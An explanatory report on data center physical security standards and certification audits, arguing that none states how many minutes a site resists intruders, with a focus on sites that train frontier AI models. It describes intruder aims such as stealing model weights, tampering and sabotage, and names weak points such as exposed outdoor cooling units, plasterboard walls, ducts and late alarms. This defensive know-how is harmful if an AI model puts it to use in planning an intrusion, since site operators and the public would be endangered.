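# Data center physical security standards and the absence of delay ratings

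## What a delay rating is and what a training site has to protect

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the machinery that powers and cools them. Its physical security is everything that keeps unauthorized people away from that equipment, such as fences, walls, doors, sensors, and guards. Several bodies publish standards for it. One widely used standard, ANSI/TIA-942 from the US Telecommunications Industry Association, grades sites on four levels, from Rated-1 to Rated-4. Like most of the others, it is largely a list of features that a site at a given level should have, and an auditor can mark each as present or absent. The list seldom includes times, so someone who reads the certificate may learn that the building has access-controlled doors and a guard post, but not how many minutes four people with power tools would need to get inside, or whether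 anybody would arrive to stop them.

A delay rating states how long a barrier, or a whole site, resists a defined attacker with defined tools. Other branches of security already work with such times. Manufacturers sell security doors with delay ratings, and the engineers who protect nuclear sites plan for delays measured in minutes and seconds.

Whether data centers should adopt delay ratings matters most where companies train frontier (the most capable) AI models. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes AI data centers as likely targets for states such as China and Russia, which may want to steal intellectual property or sabotage AI systems. So far, data center owners have largely decided for themselves how to protect their buildings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*.

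### A training site from the fence inward

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the largest sites through satellite images and permits, counts a group of nearby buildings as one AI data center if they have hardware specialized for AI and share a hardware owner or operator. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 kilometers apart, so one site may well have several fences.

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres (3.5 square kilometers), and around 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of its construction and computing equipment at $32 billion.

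Much of the equipment a training site depends on is outdoors. AI chips give off so much heat that the last stage of cooling has to be outside, in rows of fan units beside the buildings or on the roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in separate rows. A substation connects the site to the grid, and Abilene also has gas turbines. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the cooling units, generators and substation to tell an AI data center from a warehouse in satellite pictures, which anyone planning an attack can also buy.

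The buildings vary in how long they would delay an intruder, since a person with a saw could get through a tent faster than a concrete wall. Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, has weatherproof tents alongside colocation facilities (buildings that rent space to other companies' computers) and Meta's conventional data center buildings, according to an Epoch note reproduced in beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

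The building's data halls are large rooms with rows of racks. A rack is a cabinet a little over two meters tall that takes up about half a square meter of floor. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack draws in a data center without AI. The site's cables join those of outside telecommunications networks in a separate room, called the meet-me room. A building management system usually controls the cooling and ventilation.

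*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026) from the US standards agency NIST, sorts the computers by function instead. The computing zone holds the chips that do the training. The storage zone holds the data and the saved models, the access zone connects to outside networks, and administrators run everything from the management zone. An intruder who wants the model would go to a different zone from one who wants to stop the work.

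### Four aims of an intruder

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and copying them here means getting a copy off the site. Whoever has the weights has the model, and RAND warned in 2024 that this would allow nearly unlimited abuse. During training, the weights sit in memory attached to the chips, and the system regularly saves them to storage as checkpoints so that a run can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. An intruder has to reach a storage system, a chip, or a terminal with the right to copy files, and also needs the keys if the operator has encrypted the storage. The intruder does not strictly have to leave with the copy, because a hidden device could transmit the data. *Data centre physical perimeter and building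 risks for owners* (2023), guidance from the UK's protective security agency, NPSA, also warns that someone could pass material out through small ducts that bypass the security checks. Catching the thief after the copy has left the site does not recover it.

Tampering is changing equipment so that it keeps working but also serves someone else. The intruder might add a listening device to a cable, alter a server's firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) or swap a component. This requires physical access to a particular machine, perhaps only briefly. The protections in current commercial chips would not necessarily help, because their makers leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026). The intruder must get away without leaving any sign of the visit, because an operator who learns of it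 can remove the machine and inspect it. Tampering can also happen in a supplier's factory or during construction, before the site has doors to delay an intruder.

Stealing hardware is the most familiar of the four. Epoch's cost model puts servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt of computing power, which makes a 100-kilowatt rack worth roughly $2.6 million. A hardware thief has to reach the data hall, a storeroom or a loading dock. Copper thieves can target the substation instead. Facilitiesnet's *The Looming Threat Landscape for Data Centers* calls copper theft a persistent problem there and around backup power equipment. The thief must get out with a heavy load, probably by vehicle, so guards who arrive late may still stop the theft at the gate.

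Sabotage means damaging the site or halting its work, and it offers the widest choice of targets. Guo and Tomlinson list power and cooling systems among the things an attacker could hit to deny service. They add that the failure of a single node, one computer among thousands, can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks. A saboteur may never need to enter a building. Facilitiesnet reports that vandals have already targeted outdoor cabling, cooling equipment and fuel tanks. Drones bypass the fence altogether, as in Iran's March 2026 attack on Amazon data centers, which Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes. A saboteur also doesn't have to escape, and so can spend all the available time getting in, while a burglar must leave time to get out with the goods. Counter Terror Business, a trade magazine, concludes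 that stopping someone bent on destruction therefore takes more delay than stopping a burglar.

These differences already shape one proposed standard, which Thiergart and colleagues drafted for the highest of RAND's security levels. They base its building rules on US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The rules that apply depend on whether the operator mainly fears theft of weights and keys, or also fears sabotage and theft of research ideas.

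How an attacker enters matters as well as why. Forced entry means breaking or cutting through barriers without concern for being noticed, while surreptitious entry is meant to leave no sign. Forced entry is often enough for sabotage. Tampering nearly always requires surreptitious entry, and someone stealing model weights could use either.

### Detection, delay and response

Suppose a door holds for five minutes against someone with a crowbar. If a sensor detects the first blow and a guard arrives four minutes later, the intruder is still outside. If the guard takes ten minutes, the intruder has had five minutes alone in the room. Without an alarm, the strength of the door hardly matters, because the intruder can come when no one is around and take as long as the job requires. The type of sensor also matters, because an ordinary contact switch trips only when the door opens, after the five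 minutes have passed.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), a set of training slides from a US nuclear weapons laboratory, divides physical protection into detection, delay and response. Detection alerts the defenders to an intruder, and it includes a person or system judging that the alarm is real. Delay slows the intruder. Response is the arrival of people who can defeat the intruder, which an unarmed guard facing an armed team may be unable to do. Responders can arrive too late because the barriers were weak, the alarm came late or they were slow, and spending more on doors fixes only the first problem. Detection is timely when the delay still ahead of the intruder exceeds the response time. Engineers call the chance that responders arrive before the intruder finishes the probability of interruption.

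Barriers that the intruder passes before the alarm therefore add nothing to the sum. *UFC 4-021-02* (2025), the current US Defense Department criteria for electronic security, states that in any physical security strategy the timeline of delay and defeat starts only at detection.

An older Defense Department document, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), contains a worked example of an intruder path, one sequence of barriers and sensors between the outside and the target. The example's total is 8 minutes 39 seconds, which is consistent with using the middle of each range if the intruder crosses 600 feet of open ground. The last column below is calculated from those figures, assuming each fence or door sensor trips after the intruder gets through.

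| Step | Delay | Sensor | Time left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 8–10 seconds | Fence sensor | 8 min 30 s |
| Cross open ground | 10 feet per second | None | – |
| Break through an outer door, window or wall | 1–2 minutes | Door contact or glass-break sensor | 6 min |
| Break through a hardened inner door | 2–4 minutes | Door contact | 3 min |
| Work at the target | 3 minutes | Motion sensor | Under 3 min |

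Guards who need five minutes to arrive would be in time if the fence sensor or the outer door triggered the alarm. If the inner door triggered it first, they would be two minutes late, even though the barriers are the same.

The example assumes a target behind two doors. If the target were instead outdoors, such as a cooling unit 600 feet from the fence, and the work still took three minutes, the whole attack would take a little over four minutes. The same guards would then arrive too late even if the fence sensor worked perfectly. A single delay figure for the whole site would hide this difference between targets.

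### Two statements about the same door

A steel door is a feature that anyone can check by looking. Only an attack on a sample of the door can establish its performance, meaning how long it resists a given set of tools.

*LPS 1175* (2024), a standard from the British Loss Prevention Certification Board (LPCB), is an example of the second kind. It covers doors, fences and other barriers. A rating consists of a letter from A to H for the tool kit and number of attackers, followed by a number for the minimum delay in minutes: 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20. A door rated C5 has held, while locked, for at least five minutes against the tools and number of attackers that C specifies.

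The letter in a rating matters as much as the number. The Singapore Police Force's *Guidelines on Forced Entry Protection* (2026) warn that a door with a five-minute certificate against covert attack might do poorly against experienced attackers with heavy or powered tools. The guidelines also advise against comparing minutes across standards, because the tests differ. LPS 1175 uses at most two attackers, the European standard EN 1627 uses one, and the American ASTM F3038 uses six with only hand tools.

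A delay rating for a door does not apply to the whole room, because attackers go for the weakest component. The Singapore guidelines list plasterboard partitions, false ceilings and large ventilation shafts as common weak points. If a sledgehammer can open the wall in one minute, a door that resists attack for five minutes adds little protection.

Data center rules can mix feature requirements with performance requirements. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2023), in its rules for research computing sites, requires a feature, alarms on perimeter doors and windows, and a level of performance, a physical response to unauthorized access in under 60 minutes. But 60 minutes is three times the longest delay rating for a single barrier under LPS 1175. Unless responders usually arrive much sooner than the rule requires, or the intruder has to get through many barriers, they would mostly be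 investigating an intrusion that had already happened.

Standards, certification and audits are different things, though people use the words almost interchangeably. A standard is a document that sets out requirements or a test method. Certification is a formal statement by a body, ideally an independent one, that a particular product or site meets the standard. An audit is an inspection at a particular time, which may come before or after certification or be unrelated to it. For security doors, LPS 1175 is the standard. LPCB's testers attack a specimen, LPCB then certifies the product, and later factory audits check that new doors still match the one that passed. These steps don't cover how a builder installs the door on site, so the Singapore guidelines ask for qualified installers and an inspection afterwards. An operator can also build to a data center standard without seeking a certificate.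 A certificate's value depends on the requirements behind it and the checks that led to it.

Performance statements about single doors are thus routine. A comparable statement about a whole data center might be that a team of four with a specified set of tools needs at least twelve minutes after the first alarm to get from the fence to any room that holds checkpoints, and that armed responders arrive within eight. It would have to hold for every intruder path, including ducts and roofs, and it would need a separate figure for the equipment outdoors. No US government standard for AI sites settles this yet. The government's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, but Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter and the building to a separate initiative. So it is still open whether anyone could make and defend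 such a statement about a training site, and whether it would help against all four aims or only some.

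## What TIA-942, the Uptime Tiers and EN 50600 require of a building

Operators who want a grade for a building usually turn to ANSI/TIA-942, the Tiers of the Uptime Institute (a company that certifies data centers), or the European series EN 50600, which is the basis of the international standard ISO/IEC 22237. The public text of these standards gives no figure for how long a building would delay an intruder, such as twelve minutes from the fence to the checkpoints. EN 50600 comes much closer than the other two because it draws on burglar-resistance classes, which laboratories assign through timed attacks on doors.

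### TIA-942 and the measurement of uptime

TIA defines its four rated levels mostly by how much spare equipment a site has. A Rated-1 site has no spare components and a single distribution path. Rated-2 adds spare components but keeps the single path. Rated-3 adds more paths, so staff can take any piece of equipment out of service without shutting down the computers. A Rated-4 site should also survive any single failure.

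The TIA-942 rating definitions cover security only briefly. Rated-1 offers "limited protection against physical events", Rated-3 has "improved physical security" and Rated-4 has "the highest level of security", while the definition of Rated-2 omits the subject. A physical event need not involve an intruder. Henry Franc of the cable maker Belden, vice-chair of the TIA committee responsible for the standard, gives the example of a data center in a city with heavy construction nearby, whose owner may want cables to arrive by separate routes, presumably in case digging cuts one of them.

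Franc describes the ratings as a predefined checklist for measuring availability (the share of time a data center is working), but warns against relying on it too much, since a hospital and a retail store need different amounts of uptime and a fixed list doesn't account for the difference. The objection applies at least as well to security, because a company that hosts restaurant websites and a company that trains frontier models might both want Rated-3, even though they face very different attackers.

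The detailed requirements of TIA-942 are in an annex. The most widely circulated version is from the first edition (2005), which still called the grades Tiers 1 to 4. It rates telecommunications, architecture, electrical systems and mechanical systems separately, and the lowest of the four ratings becomes the overall grade. Physical security is a group of rows under architecture and has no separate grade.

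At Tier 1 those rows require little more than industrial-grade locks. Tier 2 adds guards, whose number per shift depends on the floor area, and intrusion detection on the computer-room doors. At Tiers 3 and 4, card or biometric readers control entry and exit through the computer-room doors, and anyone going from the lobby to the computer floor passes through an interlock that admits one person at a time. Cameras cover the perimeter, the parking area, the generators and the computer floor.

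The construction advice is modest. Both the 2005 annex and Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, recommend solid wood security doors with metal frames for a Tier 2 site. The annex also recommends lining the walls of security equipment and monitoring rooms with plywood at least 16 millimeters thick. This would protect the guards' screens and recorders rather than the computers, and the annex gives no figure for how long the plywood would withstand an attack.

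One row does set a level of performance. From Tier 3 upward, the security counter in the lobby needs bullet resistance of at least Level 3, and at Tier 4 the shipping and receiving counter does too. On the usual American scale, UL 752, a Level 3 barrier stops rounds from a .44 Magnum handgun. This protects the guard at the desk, who may then be able to raise the alarm, but it doesn't slow anyone who enters through a back wall.

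In the security rows, the panels that collect signals from alarms and card readers need batteries that last four hours at Tier 2, eight at Tier 3 and 24 at Tier 4. The annex does not specify how long the building must withstand an attack. It does use the word "delay" for emergency exits at the upper tiers, but there it refers to holding up people on their way out.

An auditor could check nearly all of these requirements by walking around the building, which is an advantage. But a site could meet every one of them even if the wall next to its biometric reader were plasterboard.

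The overall grade can also understate a site's physical security. A training run can resume from a checkpoint after an outage, so the site's operator might reasonably accept a single power path to save money. Under the lowest-grade rule, that site would rate poorly however thick its walls were. Differences in rated level between training sites would therefore mostly reflect their power and cooling.

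### What revision C changed

TIA published revision C, the current edition, in May 2024 (TIA, 2024). Earlier editions offered the ratings as guidance. The most consequential change for security is that revision C makes the ratings annex normative, meaning that it contains requirements. TIA adds that an operator may use any other rating system instead, so the rating tables bind only operators who choose TIA's ratings. Franc connects the change to the certification program that TIA announced in 2019, because an operator who wants the certificate has to meet the requirements in the tables. The annexes on site selection and building design also became normative.

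It is harder to tell how much the security rows changed. TIA says the revision affects physical security but gives no details. Its list of major modifications covers cable types, cabinet widths, floor loading, temperature and immersion cooling, but not barriers, guards or alarms. TIA links the revision to AI's demand for bandwidth and power, not to the risk of theft. The current tables are available only for purchase, so the public record doesn't show whether they still include the plywood and the bullet-resistant counters.

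### The Uptime Tiers

TIA based its ratings on the Uptime Institute's Tier system, which is even narrower. Uptime's topology standard grades a site's power and cooling layout, from Tier I (basic capacity) through Tier II (redundant components) and Tier III (maintenance without shutdown) to Tier IV (continued operation when equipment such as a pump fails). These definitions do not include resistance to intruders, so a building can meet Tier IV even with an unsecured door. Uptime's separate Operational Sustainability standard covers a site's staffing, operation, building and location, but the Tier number comes from the topology standard.

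Redundancy still has some value against sabotage, one of the four aims an intruder may have. A saboteur who wrecks one generator at a fault-tolerant site will probably not stop the work. But fault tolerance generally assumes one failure at a time, because accidental failures are not coordinated. A saboteur can attack both generators, and will do so if the second is a short walk from the first. Delay therefore matters here too, and it depends on the distance and barriers between the generators.

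### EN 50600 and its Protection Classes

*EN 50600-2-5* (2021), published by the European electrotechnical standards committee CENELEC, is the part of the EN 50600 series that covers security systems. TIA-942 gives a site one overall grade, but EN 50600 does not allow a single Protection Class for a whole data center. Each space gets a separate class for unauthorized access, intrusion, internal fires, other internal events such as water leaks, and external events. For instance, a generator in an isolated structure may need no fire compartment but does need protection against unauthorized access and intrusion.

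This suits a training site, where the weights and the cooling may be hundreds of meters apart and attract different attackers. The standard's spaces can be outdoors, such as those for generators and transformers. According to *EN 50600 Data Center Standard* (2025), a guide from the German certification company TÜV NORD, other parts of the series put the electrical and mechanical rooms in Protection Class 3.

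For unauthorized access, the classes depend on who may enter:

| Protection Class | Who may enter |
|---|---|
| 1 | The public, or some of it |
| 2 | All authorized people, including employees and visitors |
| 3 | Specified employees and tenants, who must accompany anyone else |
| 4 | Specified employees and tenants with an identified need, who must accompany anyone else |

The classes form nested layers. If the site has a fence, the fence is the boundary of Class 1, the building's outer walls are the boundary of Class 2, and Classes 3 and 4 lie further in. If the public can walk up to the building, its outer walls are the boundary of Class 1 and the other boundaries move inward. The 2016 edition gives the computer room as an example of Class 3, and locked cabinets or cages inside it as an example of Class 4. A pass for one area doesn't automatically open every area of a lower class.

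Crossing a boundary requires one of four levels of access control. The lowest is a key and a handwritten log. The second is an electronic card, the third combines a card with a PIN or biometric check, and the highest adds equipment that stops a second person from following the first through the door. These definitions cover only people who use doors as intended and do not specify how strong the building must be.

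Other rules do concern barriers. Every element of a boundary must have the same level of resistance to unauthorized access, and operators must design cable routes and similar pathways so that nobody can use them to pass between classes. Requiring equal resistance is a sensible way to avoid putting a strong door in a weak wall, and it does not require a delay time in minutes. However, an auditor still needs some common measure of resistance to decide whether a door and a wall are equal.

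One of these rules seems to have become weaker between editions. The 2016 text required pipes, cables and other infrastructure crossing between two classes to have protection suited to the higher class. The 2021 text requires only protection suited to the lower class. Read literally, it allows a duct from a Class 2 corridor into a Class 4 cage to have only Class 2 protection, though the general rule against unauthorized passage still applies to the duct.

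### The minutes inside the European standard

The 2016 edition of EN 50600-2-5 includes delay times by reference to another standard, contrary to the claim that data center standards contain none. *TS EN 50600-2-5* (2016), the adoption of the same text by the Turkish standards body TSE, calls for doors and windows that meet EN 1627, a European standard for burglar resistance. EN 1627 sorts products into resistance classes from RC1 to RC6, based on timed attacks with specified tools. The manufacturer SITEC lists a test time of 3–15 minutes for RC2 and 5–20 minutes for RC3; the lower figure is the resistance time and the higher one is the length of the whole test. Hodapp's *Burglary protection RC certified* gives a resistance time of 10 minutes for RC4.

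| Boundary of | Resistance class in the 2016 edition | Resistance time | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection Class 1 | RC2 | 3 minutes | Always |
| Protection Class 2 | RC3 | 5 minutes | If the risk assessment finds it necessary and the operator uses no alternative |
| Protection Class 3 | RC4 | 10 minutes | Same condition |
| Protection Class 4 | RC4 | 10 minutes | Same condition |

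The same edition contains much of the reasoning behind a delay rating. Designers must consider which tools a barrier has been proven to resist and how long it takes to penetrate the barrier with them. They must also account for these times when planning surveillance equipment. Where the boundaries of a Class 2 and a Class 3 area coincide, the resistance to forced entry must equal the sum of the resistances for the two classes, which would be 5 + 10 = 15 minutes.

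An intruder who broke through all four boundaries in turn would thus need 3 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 28 minutes on paper. That total should not go on a certificate, because the RC2 door's three-minute rating assumes tools such as screwdrivers, pliers and wedges, and someone equipped to defeat an RC4 door would get through it sooner. Only the ratings of the two innermost boundaries, which total 20 minutes, assume RC4 tools. According to Hodapp, angle grinders are included only from RC5, which the 2016 edition does not require at any boundary, although the attackers who most worry the operator of a training site could surely afford one.

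The conditions in the last column weaken the sum further. RC2 at the outermost boundary was the only resistance class that applied to every site, and the higher classes depended on the operator's risk assessment. After the first round of measures, the operator may accept the remaining risk, add protection, pass the risk to someone else, such as an insurer, or stop the risky activity. The 2021 edition keeps these options. Insurance is a reasonable way to handle the theft of racks, but a payout doesn't undo the copying of a model. TÜV NORD adds that EN 50600 sometimes requires awareness of a risk without defining in detail what to do about it.

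### The intrusion clause of 2021

The 2021 edition replaced the 2016 text, and conflicting national standards had to be withdrawn by March 2024. It separates intrusion from unauthorized access and covers intrusion in its own clause, clause 7, which has a section on levels of detection and rules for each of four Protection Classes. The clause on unauthorized access now bases its requirements for barriers on their physical construction, supplemented by technical and organizational measures. In the 2016 edition, these requirements were "not based on their physical construction".

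The burglar-resistance classes most likely moved from the security standard to CENELEC's construction standard, *EN 50600-2-1* (2021). The security standard no longer lists EN 1627 among its references, and it now points to *EN 50600-2-1* for construction. That standard covers the building itself and includes intrusion protection in its scope. TÜV NORD describes the current intrusion classes as aligned to EN 1627. CENELEC sells the text of the security standard's clause 7, and the free extract stops before it. Whether a Class 3 boundary still calls for RC4, and whether that still depends on the risk assessment, isn't public.

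CENELEC's *prEN 50600-2-5* (2020), a draft of the new edition, went out for comment in May 2020. It already contains the intrusion clause and is easy to mistake for the published standard, though its cover carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. The contents pages show that wording changed before publication. For instance, the draft's table "Technical solutions for intrusion detection" became "Options for intrusion detection". A requirement quoted from the draft may therefore not be in force.

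The international counterpart, the ISO/IEC 22237 series, came later. Part 6, the technical specification for security systems (ISO/IEC, 2018), has nearly the same scope as the 2016 European edition, without a separate item for intrusion. The full standard, ISO/IEC 22237-6, followed in February 2024, according to TÜV NORD's catalog of audit criteria, *Trusted Site Infrastructure* (2024). The standard's text is also available only for purchase.

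TÜV NORD's catalog shows that even in Europe, a certificate's headline level can reflect uptime. Its Levels 2 to 4 correspond to EN 50600 availability classes 2 to 4. Security also rises with the level. Level 3 involves more burglary resistance, and Level 4 involves a dedicated building with a protected perimeter. At Level 3 and above, any fence or wall used for the perimeter must be too far from the building for anyone to bridge the gap with portable aids such as ladders. This criterion assumes an attacker with a specific kind of tool, and an auditor can check it with a tape measure.

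### Minutes for fire

Data center rules do specify resistance in minutes for fire. TÜV NORD's catalog requires computer rooms to form their own F90 areas, a German class for construction that withstands a standard fire for 90 minutes. Under the 2016 edition of EN 50600-2-5, doors and windows in a fire wall must match the wall's rating, and the seals around cables must have passed a specified test. The standard also suggests that a room should keep working during a fire long enough to carry out a recovery plan, such as moving the room's work elsewhere.

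This is close to timely detection, and it covers the whole boundary, including the openings for cables. TÜV NORD reports that a 2023 Greek act makes EN 50600-2-5 the minimum for fire protection in new data centers, so there is a working precedent for timed ratings in these buildings. The comparison is limited because an attacker, unlike a fire, can look for the weakest wall or return with better tools, which makes it harder for laboratories to agree on a standard attacker than on a standard fire.

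### Four questions for each standard

The table below compares the standards on the information needed to judge whether guards would arrive in time. "Sold" means the answer is in text available only to buyers.

| Standard | Does it state minutes of delay? | Does it name the attacker's tools? | Does it set a response time? | Does it test the whole path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIA-942, 2005 annex | No | Only through a bullet-resistance level for guards' counters | No | No |
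| TIA-942-C (2024) | Sold | Sold | Sold | Sold |
| Uptime Tier topology | No, the Tiers grade power and cooling | No | No | No |
| EN 50600-2-5 (2016, superseded) | Yes, through EN 1627: 3, 5 or 10 minutes per boundary, mostly conditional | Yes, through EN 1627 | No figure in the access rules | No, but it adds up resistance where boundaries coincide |
| EN 50600-2-5 and 2-1 (2021) | Probably through EN 1627; details sold | Probably through EN 1627; details sold | Sold | No test in the public text, which requires equal resistance around each boundary |
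| ISO/IEC 22237-6 (2024) | Sold | Sold | Sold | Sold |

The response column contains the least. In the 2016 edition, opening an emergency exit must trigger an alarm that starts "an appropriate response", but the edition does not specify how soon anyone should come. The 2021 edition refers to European standards for alarm systems, for the transmission of alarms and for the centers that receive them. Those standards cover how the signal reaches an operator's screen, but not how a guard then gets to the door.

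German guidance has filled this gap. *S 1.10 Safe doors and windows*, from an older catalog of safeguards by Germany's information security agency, the BSI, sets RC3 as the minimum for computer center doors. An RC2 door is acceptable only in exceptional cases, such as when help arrives within two minutes. If help takes five minutes or more, RC3 is also insufficient, and the guidance recommends RC4. The same applies to the rest of the computer center's outer shell.

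These thresholds match the doors' resistance times. An RC2 door lasts three minutes, one minute longer than a two-minute response, but an RC3 door lasts five, which leaves no margin for a five-minute response. The recommendations stop at RC4 because the guidance treats RC5 and RC6 as suitable only for very special requirements. Even if the police need 20 minutes, it recommends a door rated for ten. The method works only if the alarm sounds when the attack starts, not when the door opens.

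The guidance ends with review questions that an auditor might tick off. One is whether the resistance of the doors, windows and walls matches the time help takes to arrive. A feature checklist can therefore include a yes-or-no item comparing delay with response time, provided the operator has figures for both.

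## What certification audits check, and the case for feature checklists

TIA-942 and EN 50600 are standards for buildings. Data center operators also go through information security audits, where doors and cameras are a small part of a checklist mostly about computers and staff.

Four of the frameworks behind these audits have physical requirements. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. SOC 2 is a report in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls (safeguards such as a lock, a firewall or a rule about visitors). PCI DSS applies to companies that handle payment card data. NIST SP 800-53 is the US government's catalog of controls, and FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services for federal agencies, takes its requirements from that catalog. The physical controls in these frameworks set time limits for keeping records and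 reviewing lists, but not for how long a wall should resist an intruder or how soon a guard should arrive.

### Lists with blanks

The current edition of ISO/IEC 27001, from 2022, lists 93 controls in its Annex A. Fourteen are physical, according to Smartly Rocks' *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A Explained (Pt.3)*, and they range from perimeters and entry to storage media and cabling. A company doesn't have to adopt them all. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* shows that the 2013 edition described Annex A as comprehensive, while the 2022 edition describes it as "a list of possible information security controls". The company assesses its risks, chooses its controls and writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists them and justifies any omissions from the 93. It may also add its own controls, so an operator could write a delay time into its statement, which would give the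 auditor a figure to check.

An accountant preparing a SOC 2 report uses the *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) from AICPA, the US professional body for accountants. Under criterion CC6.4, a company "restricts physical access to facilities and protected information assets" to authorized personnel "to meet the entity's objectives". The criterion has three "points of focus", which are granting access, removing it when someone no longer needs it, and reviewing who has it. All three concern permissions, and the accountant doesn't have to assess each one. AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but kept the 2017 criteria.

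In a SOC 2 engagement, "the entity's objectives" come from how the system should function and from what the company has promised its customers, for instance in contracts. If a contract promised that guards would reach the computer room within eight minutes, the accountant would have a response time to test. Other points of focus include detecting the "compromise of physical barriers" and deciding on an "appropriate response time frame" for an incident, but the company chooses the time frame, and the incident could equally be a computer virus instead of a physical intrusion.

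Requirement 9 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) is more specific, but it still accepts lock and key as an entry control if the company has a current list of everyone who holds a key. Many of its rules concern people who are, or were, allowed inside. Companies must revoke access immediately when someone leaves the job, escort visitors at all times and keep the visitor log for at least three months.

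Each PCI rule also has a stated objective, which a company may meet by other means. For entry controls, the objective is that the systems "cannot be physically accessed by unauthorized personnel". No building literally meets this objective, because anyone with enough time and the right tools can get through a wall. A delay rating would make the objective testable.

FedRAMP's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)* reproduces all 51 of NIST's physical controls and enhancements (additions to a basic control) and marks which ones belong to each of its three baselines, Classes B, C and D. Class D includes the most. Many of the controls contain blanks for the organization to fill in. For example, an organization must change its keys at an "organization-defined frequency" and keep access logs for the entry points it specifies. FedRAMP could fill in these blanks itself, but it hasn't done so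 for any of the physical controls.

The baselines also leave out several enhancements that bear on forced entry. None of the three includes round-the-clock guards or the enhancement that reads, in full, "Limit access using physical barriers". Intrusion alarms begin only at Class C. A Class B site must still control its entrances, which only makes sense if it has walls, but no control specifies how strong the walls should be. NIST's discussion of the access control, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, lets organizations decide what kind of guards they need, from professional security staff to administrative staff.

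### Monitoring, from the text to the evidence

All four frameworks cover physical access monitoring in some form. Monitoring is the control closest to detection, and any calculation of delay depends on detection.

| Framework | Requirement | Left to the organization |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001, control 7.4 | Monitor premises continuously for unauthorized physical access | The means of monitoring |
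| SOC 2, criterion CC7.2 | Monitor systems for signs of malicious acts, disasters and errors | Nearly everything; barriers appear only in a point of focus |
| PCI DSS, requirement 9.2.1.1 | Monitor entry to and exit from sensitive areas with cameras, access control devices or both | Which of the two to use |
| NIST SP 800-53, control PE-6 | Monitor access to detect and respond to incidents, and review the logs | How often to review the logs, and which events call for an extra review |

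The ISO control is a single sentence, which Cloudaware's *7.4 Physical security monitoring* quotes in full: "Premises shall be continuously monitored for unauthorized physical access." Its purpose is to detect and deter such access, according to ISACA's *A Guide to the Updated ISO/IEC 27002:2022 Standard, Part 1*. A company has to turn that sentence into a policy before anyone can audit it. ISO27001security's *ISO27k ISMS A7.4 skeleton policy on physical security monitoring* (2023) calls for guards, intruder alarms and cameras, with alarms covering all external doors, accessible windows and unoccupied areas. An auditor can check compliance with a policy like that by walking around the building and looking for windows without sensors.

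PCI DSS shows most clearly what evidence each rule requires, because it prints the auditor's instructions next to each requirement. Its rule on monitoring physical access applies to sensitive areas, which the PCI Security Standards Council defines to include data centers and server rooms. The auditor visits the entrances and exits to check that each has a camera or an access control device, and whether someone could tamper with it or switch it off. The auditor then interviews the responsible staff and examines the equipment to confirm that someone reviews the data, compares it with other records and keeps it for at least three months.

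The rule's stated benefit is that investigators can identify who entered a room and when. It doesn't require anyone to watch the cameras live or send guards when something happens. An operator can comply by having a manager review the recordings on Monday, which would provide good evidence of a Saturday night theft but wouldn't detect it in time to respond.

The NIST version, PE-6, does mention responding to incidents. It lets each organization decide how often to review access logs. TAMU-CC's *PE-6 Monitoring Physical Access*, the policy of a Texas university, requires quarterly reviews, while myctrl.tools' *PE-6 Monitoring Physical Access* gives "at least monthly" for Defense Department cloud services. Both also require a review after certain events. George Mason University's *Data Center Physical Environmental and Operational Controls Standards* meets PE-6 with access logs and cameras,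 and meets a neighboring control, on physical access to transmission lines, with cable trays. Trays keep cables tidy and off the floor, but they would do little to stop someone already in the room from attaching a listening device.

In an older AT&T worksheet, *Physical and Environmental Protection High Impact* (2018), the assessor marks each requirement S or N, notes the documents examined and the people interviewed, and adds initials and a date. The worksheet includes a physical test to verify that keys, locks and card readers "function properly". The assessor checks that a card reader opens the door for the right card and keeps it shut for the wrong one, but does not try to force the door.

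### The gap analysis of February 2026

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, has examined how well such frameworks suit data centers that have one owner and one tenant and are used to train frontier models. The standards in its gap analysis include ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53, two other NIST frameworks for cybersecurity and AI risk, and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The think tank identifies what each standard assumes about a data center's architecture, where security can be enforced and what operators can see, then looks for where those assumptions fail in a training cluster.

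The main finding is that the designers of these standards didn't have AI training in mind. Most of the gaps are inside the computers. For example, tools that inspect traffic entering and leaving a network capture little of a training run's traffic, because most of it passes between chips. The analysis describes the existing standards as effective in the environments they were built for, and does not call them wrong or insufficient.

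On physical security, the analysis concludes that buildings and their control systems matter more once the adversary is a capable state. The specific shortfall on its list of key gaps is that, outside classified settings, data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against emanations, the electromagnetic signals that leak from equipment and that a nearby spy could pick up. For example, none of FedRAMP's three baselines includes the NIST control on emanations. Delay and response times are not on the list, perhaps because the analysis surveyed standards that are mostly about information. Their absence is weak evidence that delay doesn't matter.

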